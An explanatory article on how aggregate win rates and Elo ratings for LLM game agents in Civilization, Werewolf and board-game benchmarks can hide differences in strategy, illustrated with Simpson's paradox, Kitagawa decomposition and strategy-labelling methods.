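# Why a single ranking can hide how AI agents play, and how to find the differences

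## How AI agents are rated in games with several ways to win

Two AI agents can have the same rating in a strategy game even if one nearly always tries to win through science and the other through conquest. *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in the computer game Civilization V, after comparing two language models with the game's built-in computer player over 2,327 complete games. Neither model's win rate differed measurably from the built-in player's, but GPT-OSS-120B spent 44 percentage points more of its time aiming for conquest than the built-in player did, while GLM-4.6 spread its efforts more evenly.

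Most AI leaderboards for games publish an aggregate ranking, which orders agents by one number computed over all their games. In chess, where checkmate is the only objective, this ranking leaves out only how an agent plays. In Civilization, which has at least four objectives, it also leaves out which ones an agent pursues, and that choice shapes the agent's economy, army and alliances for hundreds of turns.

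### The agent: a model and its harness

A large language model takes in and produces text, so it cannot look at a map or move a unit by itself. Software called a harness turns the state of the game into something the model can read, passes the model's replies back to the game as moves, and may add memory or helper programs. An agent configuration is the model together with the harness, prompts (written instructions) and tools it uses to play. Game benchmarks rate the whole configuration, not the model alone. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) rated twelve configurations in ten modern board games. They defined each participant by its exact model version, harness, prompts, tools, memory scope, runtime settings and budget.

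Harnesses differ a great deal, even for closely related games. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Civilization V, but the model acts only as a strategist. Each turn it receives a written report on progress towards victory, the other players, its cities, its forces and recent events. It then chooses a victory to aim for, a technology to research and a policy to adopt, and sets 34 numerical weights, such as how much to value gold or how aggressively to fight. The game's built-in AI moves the units and runs the cities to match. Because the same AI carries out every agent's orders, differences in results should come mostly from strategy. They also come from how well a model handles the controls, and Chen and colleagues concede that it is hard to know what a setting like "offense = 75" will do. Results also depend on how the model receives the report. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 was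 rated 99 points lower when a weaker model first condensed parts of the report for it.

A separate project with the same name, *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), uses the sequel, Civilization VI. Its harness gives the model 76 tools and leaves it to do everything, down to moving individual units, which takes thousands of tool calls per game. The model gets only the information it requests, so its input won't show that a rival is close to winning until it calls the tool that reports progress towards victory. The Civilization V benchmark provides that information automatically every turn, so the two benchmarks reward somewhat different abilities even where the strategic problem is similar.

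Evaluators like games because they end in a clear result and become harder as the opponents improve. With a fixed set of questions, a model may have seen the answers in its training data, and the test no longer separates the best models once they score near 100%. *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, Google's August 2025 announcement of Game Arena, a public platform where models play each other, makes these points. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, adds that games are a contained setting for studying conduct such as deception, which the party game Werewolf requires of some players. Google also makes the much larger claim that success in games is a signal of "general problem-solving intelligence", but Chen and colleagues warn against extending their own results to competence in the real world. A game result supports a claim only about one configuration, in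 one game, against the opponents it met.

### Civilization V in outline

Civilization V is a turn-based strategy game released by Firaxis Games in 2010. Each player leads a people from prehistory into the future, founding cities, researching technologies, adopting policies, trading, negotiating and fighting on a map that is mostly hidden at first. There are no fixed teams, and an ally may later attack. Games in the 2025 experiments had four players and lasted about 375 turns on average, while games in the 2026 benchmark have eight players. Both use Vox Populi, a free, community-made modification that changes many rules and strengthens the built-in AI.

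A victory type is one of the ways in which the rules allow a player to win. An agent in the Civilization V benchmark can aim for four of them. Leaving aside the details that Vox Populi changes, they are:

- **Domination:** control the original capital of every player.
- **Science:** be the first to build and launch a spaceship.
- **Culture:** become influential with all the other civilizations, mainly through tourism.
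- **Diplomacy:** win enough support from other civilizations and from city-states, the small neutral powers on the map, to carry a vote for world leader.

If nobody achieves any of these before the turns run out, the player with the highest score can win. Civilization VI has six victory types: the same four, plus religion and score.

All these routes draw on the same cities and treasury, so pursuing one usually means neglecting another. A player may also switch routes partway through, or win by one it took up late. It therefore helps to record the victory type an agent is aiming for, which is mainly what "strategy" means in Civilization, separately from the type by which it wins. Chen and colleagues logged both in the 2025 experiments. GPT-OSS-120B aimed for domination more often than the built-in player did, and domination's share of its victories was about 31 percentage points higher.

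### Win rate, placement score and Elo rating

The simplest measure is the win rate, the number of games an agent wins divided by the number it plays. What counts as a good win rate depends on the number of players, since evenly matched players each win 50% of two-player games, 25% of four-player games and 12.5% of eight-player games. The win rate also leaves out most of the information in a long game. An eight-player match yields one win and seven identical losses, even if one loser was a turn away from victory and another collapsed early. On the Civilization VI benchmark, Andrews and colleagues recorded three wins in 23 games, too few to tell the models apart.

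A placement score takes the whole finishing order into account. It is the share of opponents that an agent outranks, with ties counting half:

placement score = (opponents outranked + ½ × opponents tied) / (all opponents)

In a three-player match, the winner scores 1, the runner-up 0.5 and the last player 0. Two players who tie for first each score (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The average over all players is always 0.5, regardless of the number of players, which makes the score easier to interpret than a win rate. Zhang and colleagues average an agent's scores over its twelve matches in each board game, then average the results over the ten games with equal weight.

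Even a placement score can hide how often an agent wins. Suppose one agent finishes second in every three-player match, and another finishes first in half of its matches and last in the other half. Both have a placement score of 50%, although the first agent never wins.

Neither measure allows for the strength of the opposition. The Elo rating, which the chess master Arpad Elo devised for his own game, does. Each agent receives one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how often one agent beats the other. If A and B have the ratings Ra and Rb, the predicted chance that A beats B is

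p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

When an agent rated 1600 plays one rated 1500, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is about 0.56, so p is 1/1.56, and the higher-rated agent is expected to win about 64% of games. With a lead of 200 points, it is expected to win 76%, and with a lead of 400 points, 91%, or odds of ten to one.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every agent's rating changes no prediction, and each benchmark can have its own reference point. Zhang and colleagues set the average of their twelve configurations to 1500, while in the Civilization V benchmark 1500 is the level of the built-in AI. A rating of 1600 in one therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1600 in the other.

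Chess federations adjust ratings as new results come in. Benchmarks more often fit all the ratings at once with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that uses the same formula. Fitting finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely. With those ratings, each agent's total predicted wins against the opponents it faced equal its actual total. The match is only approximate for Zhang and colleagues, who add a small penalty that pulls extreme ratings towards the average. The order of the games doesn't affect the ratings, which is reasonable only if agents do not improve or decline from game to game. Chen and colleagues assume their agents don't, because the agents carry no memory from one game to the next.

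The formula compares two players at a time, so the result of a game with more players must first be converted into pairwise results. The usual method treats every pair of players as if they had played each other and counts the higher finisher as the winner. If A finishes first, B second and C third, the match yields three results: A beat B, A beat C and B beat C. An eight-player game yields 28 results. Zhang and colleagues give each pair in their three-player matches a weight of one half, so a player's two comparisons together count as much as one two-player game.

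After this conversion, the rating predicts how likely an agent is to finish ahead of a given opponent, which is easier than winning. An agent rated 1600 at a table with seven agents rated 1500 has a 64% chance of finishing above any particular one of them. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the standard extension of the rating model to whole finishing orders, its chance of finishing above all seven is only about 20%. If it were also rated 1500, that chance would be 12.5%.

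Board games that end in a count of points supply a finishing order for free. Civilization V declares a winner, and the obvious way to order the losers, the score that the game itself keeps, turns out to be a poor guide except in games that end in domination. Chen and colleagues therefore estimate the order:

1. They train a statistical model on turn-by-turn records to estimate each player's chance of winning at every turn.
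2. They average those chances over the game, giving later turns more weight, and express each player's average relative to the strongest player's.
3. They apply a correction that keeps the actual winner on top, which came into play in 146 of 551 games.
4. They adjust for the civilization each player happened to draw, and fit Bradley-Terry ratings to the result.

The adjustment in the last step matters because, in the 2025 experiments, playing as the Songhai raised the win rate by almost 32 percentage points, far more than any difference between the models and the built-in player. The correction for the winner matters less, since the top ten positions stay the same without it. A rating on this benchmark mostly measures how strong an agent's position was during its games, so an agent that often leads but fails to win could rate higher than its victories alone would justify.

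### Three questions and one number

Leaderboard readers may want to know how often an agent wins, what strategy it wins with, or which opponents it beats. Final results are enough to show how often it wins. To identify its strategy, an evaluator needs the type of each victory and a log of what the agent was aiming for during the game. To see which opponents it beats, the evaluator needs separate results for each pair of agents.

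None of the formulas above accounts for strategy, so a victory by spaceship and a victory by conquest both count as one win. The Elo rating accounts for opponents, but only for their strength. Because the ratings are fitted to match each agent's total wins, an agent that beats the strong players and loses to the weak ones can receive the same rating as an agent with the opposite record. If A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, no set of ratings can reproduce the results.

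In practice, these questions are hard to separate. The language models in the 2025 experiments always faced three copies of the built-in AI, so their win rates only measure play against that opponent. In the 2026 benchmark, several language models play in the same game, and two agents with the same target hinder each other. Chen and colleagues argue that this happened to the two configurations of Sonnet 4.5, which appeared in the same games and both pursued science most of the time. A low rating in such a case may reflect a weak agent, a poor choice of strategy or competition from agents with the same target.

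A single rating still has advantages. It requires only the results of games, and it uses all of them. This matters when games are expensive. One full game on the Civilization VI benchmark costs between 31 and 229 dollars in model fees and takes two to eight hours, and dividing 20 or 30 such games by strategy leaves only a handful in each group. A rating also makes it possible to compare agents that have never played each other. A new agent can join the Civilization V benchmark's ranking after a few dozen games against some of the other agents, without anyone rerunning the earlier games. A single rating is also easier to read than a table with a row for every pair of opponents.

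The ranking also has some predictive value for games that weren't used to produce it. Zhang and colleagues ranked their twelve configurations by average placement score in nine of the ten board games, checked the ranking against the tenth, and repeated this with each game left out in turn. On average, the ranking put 83.9% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. This ranged from 75% in Splendor, a short game of collecting gems and buying cards, to 94% in the tile-laying game Carcassonne. Someone choosing between configurations for a similar new game, with no other information, would do well to pick the higher-ranked one.

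## How averaging over strategies hides differences

An agent's overall win rate is an average of its win rates with each strategy, weighted by how often it uses them. Suppose an evaluator files every game an agent has played under one strategy, for example the victory type it aimed for longest. Each game then belongs to exactly one group, and

overall win rate = sum over strategies of (share of games using the strategy × win rate with that strategy)

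or, in symbols, W = Σ sₖwₖ, where the shares sₖ add up to 1. If an agent plays 60 games for science and wins 12, and plays 40 for conquest and wins 16, its overall win rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 40% = 28%, which matches its 28 wins in 100 games.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any game and any way of sorting the games. It also holds for an average placement score. In Civilization V, which has four victory types to aim for, the formula combines four win rates and four shares into one number, so very different sets of rates and shares can produce the same result.

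### Equal win rates from opposite strengths

Agents A and B are invented. Both win a quarter of their games.

| Agent | Share of games using science | Win rate with science | Share of games using conquest | Win rate with conquest | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 20% | 45% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 45% | 80% | 20% | 25% |

A's overall win rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 45% = 16% + 9% = 25%. B's is also 25%, because its sum has the same two products in the opposite order. These overall rates give no reason to prefer either agent, but B is the better choice for science and A for conquest, because each agent is better than the other at the strategy it seldom uses.

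*AI Cartography* (2026) proves that whenever a benchmark's test questions draw on more than one ability, two AI systems can have the same total score but different abilities. In the proof, one system's advantage in one ability offsets the other system's advantage in a different ability, much as A and B trade science for conquest.

Something similar happens on Arena, a website where users compare two language models' answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. They counted a vote as cancelled if another vote on the same two models went the other way. The paper's figures for the share of decisive votes that cancelled vary from nearly two thirds to 72%. In a single ranking fitted to all the votes, no model in the top 50 had more than a 53% predicted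 chance of beating another. When they ranked the models separately by language, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings grew about a hundredfold. Grok-4, one of the top five overall, came last for Afro-Asiatic languages.

Cancelled votes alone prove little, since two evenly matched models would produce many of them within any one language. The separate rankings are better evidence. Small groups of votes tend to give extreme ratings, so some of the rankings' extra spread must be noise, but the spread was also much larger than in randomly drawn groups.

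The Civilization V benchmark has a similar but less clear-cut pair. Sonnet 4.5, reading the full report itself, was rated 1497, and MiniMax-M2.5, reading condensed briefings, was rated 1491. According to Chen and colleagues, Sonnet spent 65% of its game time aiming for science, while MiniMax divided most of its time between culture and domination. Without the briefings, MiniMax also resembled agent A in one respect. It chose culture most often but had its highest rating in games where it mainly pursued diplomacy, although there were few of those.

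### A better agent with a lower win rate

Averaging can also rank two agents in the wrong order. In another invented example, Agent C is five percentage points ahead of Agent D with both strategies.

| Agent | Share of games using science | Win rate with science | Share of games using conquest | Win rate with conquest | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 33% |
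| D | 10% | 25% | 90% | 55% | 52% |

D finishes 19 points ahead overall because conquest wins far more often than science for both agents, and D nearly always chooses it.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though others had described the effect around 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives an example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger proportion of known cases were fatal in Italy than in China, but within every age group the proportion was larger in China. Age plays the same role in this example as strategy does in the comparison of C and D.

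A reversal requires the two agents to use different mixes of strategies. If C and D both used science in half their games, C would win 45% and D 40%, and C would keep its five-point lead under any other shared mix. Their ranges of win rates across strategies must also overlap. An agent's overall win rate can't fall outside its range, so if C's worst strategy did better than D's best, no mix could put D ahead. C's rates run from 30% to 60% and D's from 25% to 55%, so they overlap between 30% and 55%.

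The encyclopedia cites simulations that put the probability of a full reversal in random data at 3% or less. That figure is of limited use for game agents because they often have strong and lasting preferences. An average can also mislead without reversing anything, as with A and B.

Many leaderboards avoid the problem by giving every competitor the same mix of tasks. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a mathematical model of competition between AI developers, in which categories such as maths and coding have the same fixed weights for every developer. Google's Game Arena covers ten games, some with many more matches than others. Its combined ranking gives each game the same total weight so that the busiest games don't dominate (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Schedule, Rank, Profile*). An evaluator can set the weights for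 categories of prompts or for a list of games. But in a game of Civilization, the agent chooses which victory to pursue, and so sets its own weights.

### Splitting a gap into mix and strength

Demographers have long faced the same problem with death rates. A country may have a high death rate because its people are old or because people of every age die more often. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a way to divide the difference between two rates into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates within each group. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula. For two game agents it becomes:

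- **Mix part:** for each strategy, multiply the difference between the agents' shares by the average of their two win rates, then add up the results.
- **Strength part:** for each strategy, multiply the difference between the agents' win rates by the average of their two shares, then add up the results.

The two parts always add up to the whole gap. For C minus D, in percentage points:

| Strategy | Mix part | Strength part |
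|---|---|---|
| Science | (90% − 10%) × 27.5 = +22 | (30 − 25) × 50% = +2.5 |
| Conquest | (10% − 90%) × 57.5 = −46 | (60 − 55) × 50% = +2.5 |
| Total | −24 | +5 |

C loses 24 points through its mix of strategies and gains 5 through its strength, which gives the observed gap of −19. In the mix column, only the total has a clear meaning, because using science more often means using conquest less.

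The method needs only the shares and the win rates, so a reader can apply it to published results without the records of individual games. It also works for outcomes other than death. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* applies it to the probability of surviving cancer, and a win rate is also a probability.

It is safer to express the parts in points than as percentages, which make no sense when the parts have opposite signs. The mix part, for example, would "explain" 126% of the gap between C and D. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, a study of a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, corrects a percentage of this kind. Mortality there fell by 7.56 per 1,000 births. Lower mortality among babies of similar weight contributed −8.01, and a change in the distribution of birthweights contributed +0.45. The paper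 withdraws an earlier statement that about 95% of the improvement came from the first part, because the calculation ignored the signs.

The totals can also hide differences that cancel out. For A and B, the mix part and the strength part are both zero, even though the agents are very different, because the strength terms of −12.5 points for science and +12.5 for conquest add up to zero. Evaluators who use this method should therefore publish the strength term for each strategy as well as the total.

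Kitagawa also proposed a three-part version, which handles this case better. It starts from one agent and changes one thing at a time. Starting from B, changing only the shares to A's would raise the win rate from 25% to 40%, because B plays science well and would then play it in 80% of games. Changing only the win rates to A's would also raise it to 40%. Making both changes gives A, which wins 25%. The mix and strength parts are therefore +15 points each, and the third part, the interaction, is −30 because each agent is relatively weak at the strategy it uses most. For C and D the interaction is zero, since C's advantage is five points with either strategy.

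*The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which uses the method to compare deaths among women and men, warns that splitting a difference into these parts is arithmetic and does not by itself identify a cause. By the formula, C would win 57% of its games if it adopted D's mix. That forecast assumes C would still win 60% of the time with conquest after attempting it nine times as often. The assumption is probably wrong if C now attempts conquest only when it has a weak neighbour.

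### When several players want the same victory

A strategy's win rate can also depend on what the other players do. In a hypothetical game where the players who pursue science are equally good at it, a player who is the only one pursuing it wins 30% of the time. If two players pursue it, the chance that one of them wins rises to 40%, or 20% each. With three, it rises to 45%, or 15% each.

Suppose an invented agent, E, pursues science in every game. It wins 22.5% of its games if it is the only player pursuing science in half of them and has two rivals for science in the other half. It wins 15% if it always has two such rivals. E plays equally well in both cases. Its win rate with science is also a weighted average, taken over the number of players competing for the same victory, and the schedule of games partly determines the weights.

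This effect, called crowding, also limits the advice a table of win rates can support. If conquest wins most often and every agent switches to it, its win rate will fall, because each game still has only one winner. In an eight-player game where everyone plays the same strategy and somebody always wins, the average win rate is 12.5%, however skilled the players are.

Chen and colleagues suspect that crowding affected the results of the two Sonnet 4.5 configurations, which committed heavily to science in nearly 90% of their games. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested with this schedule because none of the 28 games included only one of the two configurations. The other language models' two configurations also always played in the same games. If both configurations of a model usually pursue the same victory, each is likely to face a rival for it more often than an agent that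 varies its aims. The benchmark may therefore underrate specialists, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Why Elo ratings have the same problem

Elo ratings average over strategies just as win rates do. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) describes Bradley-Terry as the only statistical model of paired comparisons for which the number of wins is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that the ratings can be calculated from just the schedule of games and each agent's total wins. If all agents play each other equally often, the ratings rank them in the same order as their win rates, a familiar result that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions* restates. Any reversal in the win rates then also appears in the ratings.

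Suppose that C and D achieved their win rates in two-player games against an opponent rated 1500. The Elo formula gives these ratings:

| Agent | Science games only | Conquest games only | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1353 | 1570 | 1377 |
| D | 1309 | 1535 | 1514 |

C is rated higher than D with each strategy, yet D is 137 points ahead overall. More games would make these numbers more precise but would not remove the reversal.

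When two agents use the same mix of strategies, averaging keeps them in the right order but can still change the size of the gap between their Elo ratings. Win rates don't have this problem. A difference in Elo is a difference in the logarithm of the odds of winning, and averaging over strategies can shrink it. Suppose two more invented agents, F and G, use science and conquest equally often against the same opponent. F wins 91% of its science games and 50% of its conquest games, while G wins 50% and 9%. F is about 400 points ahead with each strategy, but their overall win rates are about 70% and 30%, a gap of only about 300 points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same effect in medical trials, where the odds ratio for a whole population can be smaller than the ratio in every group, even when the groups are perfectly balanced.

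The Civilization V ratings come from estimated standings instead of wins, so these calculations don't apply to them exactly, but they average over strategies in the same way.

### Choosing a good strategy as a skill

One could object that D deserves its higher rating. If conquest wins more often than science, an agent that usually chooses conquest shows good judgement, and a measure of strategic ability should reward that.

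The objection is right about one important use of the overall number. In a medical trial, researchers compare men with men and women with women because a drug doesn't change a patient's sex, but an agent chooses its strategy. The encyclopedia discusses a closer parallel, involving contraceptive pills and blood clots. The pills can cause clots through a chemical in the blood, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. To find the pills' net effect, researchers should not separate women by whether they became pregnant, because preventing pregnancy is part of what the pills do. Choosing a strategy is likewise part of what an agent does, so someone who must enter either C or D in another tournament with the same rules, opponents and harness should enter D.

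The overall number is much less useful for explaining the result. A developer who saw only 33% and 52% might try to improve how C plays each strategy, even though C already plays both better than D. C's weakness is choosing between them, and changing its prompt might be enough to fix that. An agent's mix of strategies doesn't always reflect its judgement, either. It may favour science because its instructions mention technology first, or because its harness makes armies awkward to control.

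The average is also a poor guide when the mix of strategies changes. If the organisers told both agents to pursue conquest and their win rates stayed the same, C should win 60% of its games and D 55%. If they removed conquest from the game, C should again lead, by 30% to 25%.

Much smaller changes can alter the mix of strategies. In the Civilization V benchmark, condensed briefings raised the share of game time Sonnet 4.5 spent on science from 65% to 78%, and the share DeepSeek-V3.2 spent on diplomacy from 27% to 47%. Sonnet's overall rating fell 99 points with the briefings, but the two ratings don't show how much of that fall came from pursuing science even more often and how much from playing worse.

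## Choosing what to split the results by

To find out how much of a fall like Sonnet's comes from its choice of strategy, an evaluator has to label each game and group the games by label. The label can record the role the game assigned, the strategy the agent chose, or the type of victory it achieved.

| Label | Example | Games that have one | What an evaluator can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | Playing White in chess | All | How well an agent plays each role |
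| Chosen | Aiming for science in Civilization | All, if the logs record it | Which strategies an agent prefers, and how often it wins with each |
| Achieved | Winning by spaceship | Only the agent's wins | How its wins divide between victory types |

The type of victory an agent achieved is the easiest to find, but it can't give a win rate. All three wins that Andrews and colleagues recorded in Civilization VI were science victories. The win rate among games labeled "science victory" is 100% for any agent, because only wins get that label. Calculating a useful win rate requires counting failed attempts too. Suppose an agent tried science in 150 games and won 15, and tried conquest in 10 games and won 5. It won 10% of the time with science and 50% with conquest, but counting only its wins would make it look like a science specialist.

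### Assigned roles and the Werewolf benchmarks

An assigned role makes the cleanest split because the agent doesn't choose it. If the organisers assign roles at random or in equal numbers, no agent can save a role for games where it is already doing well. On Google's Game Arena, for example, each pair of models plays 40 games of chess, and each model plays white in 20 of them (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Game Arena*).

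In the party game Werewolf, the roles call for opposite skills. A few players are secretly werewolves and know who the other werewolves are, while the villagers start out knowing only their own roles. Each night the werewolves choose a player to eliminate, and each day the survivors debate and vote on whom to expel. The villagers win if they get rid of every werewolf, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as villagers. Werewolves therefore have to deceive the villagers, who have to detect the deception. Some villagers also have special powers, such as the Seer, who learns one player's role each night, and the Doctor, who protects one player from the werewolves.

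The simplest way to split the results is by side. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) uses a separate win rate for each side alongside the overall win rate. Role-conditioned Elo gives each model one rating from its games as a werewolf and another from its games as a villager.

The French start-up Foaster.ai used this method in 2025. Each of seven models played ten matches against every other, which made 60 matches per model and 210 in all. One model played both werewolves and its opponent played all four villagers, so no result depended on a third model. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the ratings. Four of the seven models were:

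| Model | Overall | As werewolf | As villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1492 | 1508 | 1476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1261 | 1163 | 1360 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1188 | 1103 | 1273 |
| Kimi-K2 | 1130 | 1168 | 1091 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 131 points ahead of Kimi-K2 overall, but the two were level as werewolves. The whole gap came from their games as villagers, where Gemini led by 269 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating was 197 points higher as a villager than as a werewolf. About half of that gap is due to the side rather than the model, because villager ratings averaged about 100 points higher than werewolf ratings across the seven models. GPT-5's two ratings were nearly equal, so compared with the average gap, it did relatively better as a werewolf. But it lost only two of its 60 matches, which is far too few to show on which side it was weaker.

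The size of a side's advantage depends on the rules. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in 500 games under each of four sets of rules. The villagers won 73.4% of games under the standard rules, which let the Seer reveal itself at once and the Doctor protect it every night. They won 56.7% after the researchers barred the Doctor from protecting the same player twice in a row and made several other changes. Comparing different models in the same role is therefore safer than comparing one model's ratings across roles.

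The main Werewolf tournament on Game Arena had eight newer models play 31,472 games. Each game has two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers. Several models share a team, so a model can win or lose because of its teammates. The Seer fills one seat in eight, so if a model wins 20 percentage points less often in that role, its overall win rate falls by only 2.5 points.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues weight the roles differently, by treating the evaluation itself as a game:

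1. They calculate each model's win rate in each role.
2. They imagine two contestants, who each pick a model, and a referee, who picks a role. A contestant scores the amount by which its model's win rate in that role exceeds the other's. The referee scores the size of the difference in either direction, and so favours roles that separate the models.
3. They tone down differences between uncertain win rates, so that a role with noisy results doesn't dominate.
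4. They look for an equilibrium, a pattern of picks from which neither the contestants nor the referee would gain by departing. Of the possible equilibria, they take the one that spreads the picks most widely.
5. They rate each model by its average advantage over the opponents and roles in that equilibrium, and divide the rating into a contribution from each role.

The two Gemini 3 models ranked highest, with positive contributions on both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had negative contributions as the Seer, perhaps because they struggled to share what they knew without drawing suspicion. GPT-5 mini did badly in every role. Ordinary Elo ratings put all eight models in the same order, but the split by role also showed Sonnet's developers which role to work on. The public leaderboard that Kelly presented in February 2026 showed only the combined rating, so visitors could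 not have seen this.

Other benchmarks measure what players do in each role as well as whether they win. *SocialGym* (2026) counts votes over 270 games. Playing for the village, five models cast between 63% and 77% of their votes against werewolves, compared with about 40% for random voting. GPT-5-mini had the best record of the five, although it came last on Game Arena, where it faced a stronger field. *WOLF*, by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, examines single statements. Werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns, and the other players' judgements of who was being deceptive were right only about 52% of the time.

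Finer splits need more games. *WereWolf-Plus* (Xia, Song and colleagues, 2025) has a separate measure for every special role. It scores the Hunter, who may shoot one player when eliminated, by how often that shot hits a werewolf. The model Doubao scored 0.25 against one opponent and 0 against another, but with ten games per pairing and at most one shot per game, a shot or two could produce that difference.

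### Labelling a strategy that the agent chose

Civilization normally leaves the choice of strategy to the player, so the evaluator has to work out which one an agent followed. The simplest way is to have the agent declare its target and record the answer, but agents often fail to do what they announce. Andrews and colleagues took 142 concrete commitments from agents' diaries, such as founding a second city, and checked whether the agents carried them out within the next ten turns. With half credit for partial success, the three models' rates ranged from 48.2% to 65.8%. Allowing 20 turns instead of ten raised the combined rate only from 57.7% to 63.4%.

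This is indirect evidence about declared strategies. An agent may drop a small task for good reasons, or neglect several such tasks while still pursuing the victory it named. Declarations should also be more reliable in the Civilization V benchmark, where the declared target helps steer the built-in AI.

Agents also change targets during a game. An evaluator can still give each game one label by using the target the agent held longest, as the Civilization V benchmark does. An agent that spends 40% of a game on culture, 35% on conquest and 25% on science then counts as a culture player, although it spent most of the game on other targets. This method can also make risky strategies look more successful than they are. If an agent soon abandons conquest whenever its first attack fails, those games count under another target, and the games labeled conquest are mostly those in which the attack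 went well.

Another approach is to ignore declarations and label agents by their actions, using a rule such as "conquest if more than half of production went to the army". This rule could mislabel a science player that builds a large army because it is under threat. Rules that refer to success are worse. If "conquest" means capturing at least two capitals, agents that try conquest but capture fewer are counted in another group, which automatically raises conquest's win rate.

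A trained classifier can replace handwritten rules. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) trains one on artificial examples of four standard strategies for repeated games, including tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The classifier estimates which of the four a language model is following. It has no category for any other strategy, so the paper analyzes predictions with less than 90% confidence separately.

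Clustering needs no list of strategies in advance. An algorithm groups games with similar records, and researchers then work out what the games in each group have in common. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) applies this to 760 records of people and language models playing a simplified race to develop AI. Each record has 15 numbers: the player's action, the opponent's action and the gap in progress between them for each of the first five rounds. The algorithm found eleven groups and left unusual cases unassigned. The groups were related to the outcome of the game, but the gap in progress was one of the inputs, so some groups may partly reflect who was ahead rather than what the players were trying to do. For the same reason, an evaluator who wants to find strategies in Civilization should keep measures of success, such as score, out of the clustering data.

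### Checking the labels

Whatever the method, someone should read a random sample of games and label them by hand without seeing the automatic labels. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading when one strategy dominates. Suppose two methods each label 90% of an agent's games "science", but pick those games at random. They will still agree on 82% of games (0.9² + 0.1²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

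kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two methods agreed on 92% of these games, where chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa would be only (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56.

Andrews and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to decide whether agents had carried out their commitments, and one researcher independently labelled a sample of 100. The model and the researcher also agreed on 92%, but kappa was 0.87 because the labels were less lopsided, so chance would have produced agreement on only about 38%.

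The same calculation works for two automatic methods, such as declared targets and a rule about spending. The games where they disagree are the most worth reading by hand. It also helps to repeat the whole analysis with each method's labels. If conquest is an agent's best strategy by declared target but its worst by spending, neither result deserves much trust.

### When the choice depends on the position

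Even when strategies are labelled correctly, comparing their win rates can mislead, because an agent may choose its strategy based on circumstances that also affect its chance of winning. This is called a selection effect. Suppose an agent wins 50% of games after a strong start and 5% after a weak one, whichever strategy it chooses. If it pursues conquest only after a strong start and science otherwise, conquest will have a 50% win rate and science 5%.

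| Start | Target | Games | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Conquest | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Weak | Science | 60 | 3 | 5% |

The choice between conquest and science made no difference, although conquest looks ten times as successful. The agent would still have won 23 of the 100 games if it had pursued either one in every game.

Comparisons between agents also become misleading. A second agent that is equally skilled but attempts conquest in every game would win 23% of its conquest games. It would seem less than half as good at conquest as the first agent, only because it also attempts conquest after weak starts.

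Evidence suggests that real agents choose in this way, though often in the opposite direction. In the Civilization V benchmark, most language models change their target between about two and six times per game. Chen and colleagues found that most of these changes came when the agent's estimated chance of winning was well below 12.5%, the average for an eight-player game. The agent therefore often starts pursuing its new target from a bad position. This could partly explain why MiniMax-M2.5 had a higher rating with diplomacy than with culture, its usual choice. It switched to culture more than to any other target, and if it did so mainly when it was losing, its culture rating may understate how well it plays that strategy. Chen and colleagues leave open whether such mismatches between choice and rating are a weakness or a natural response to pressure. The changes of target also don't show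 how much selection distorts the ratings.

### Reducing the selection effect, and what it costs

The easiest remedy is to label each game by the agent's target at a fixed early turn and keep that label whatever happens later. Medical researchers similarly group patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if some stopped taking it. If the invented agent begins every game aiming for science, all 100 games fall into one group with a win rate of 23%, so the false contrast disappears.

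But an early label measures the effect of starting with a plan, not of carrying it out, and it may mean little for an agent that pivots six times. It is also hard to decide which turn to take the label from. Chen and colleagues ignore pivots in the first 25 turns as noise, which suggests that very early targets are tentative, but later ones may already reflect how the game is going. Even on the first turn, an agent may choose conquest because it has drawn a warlike civilization.

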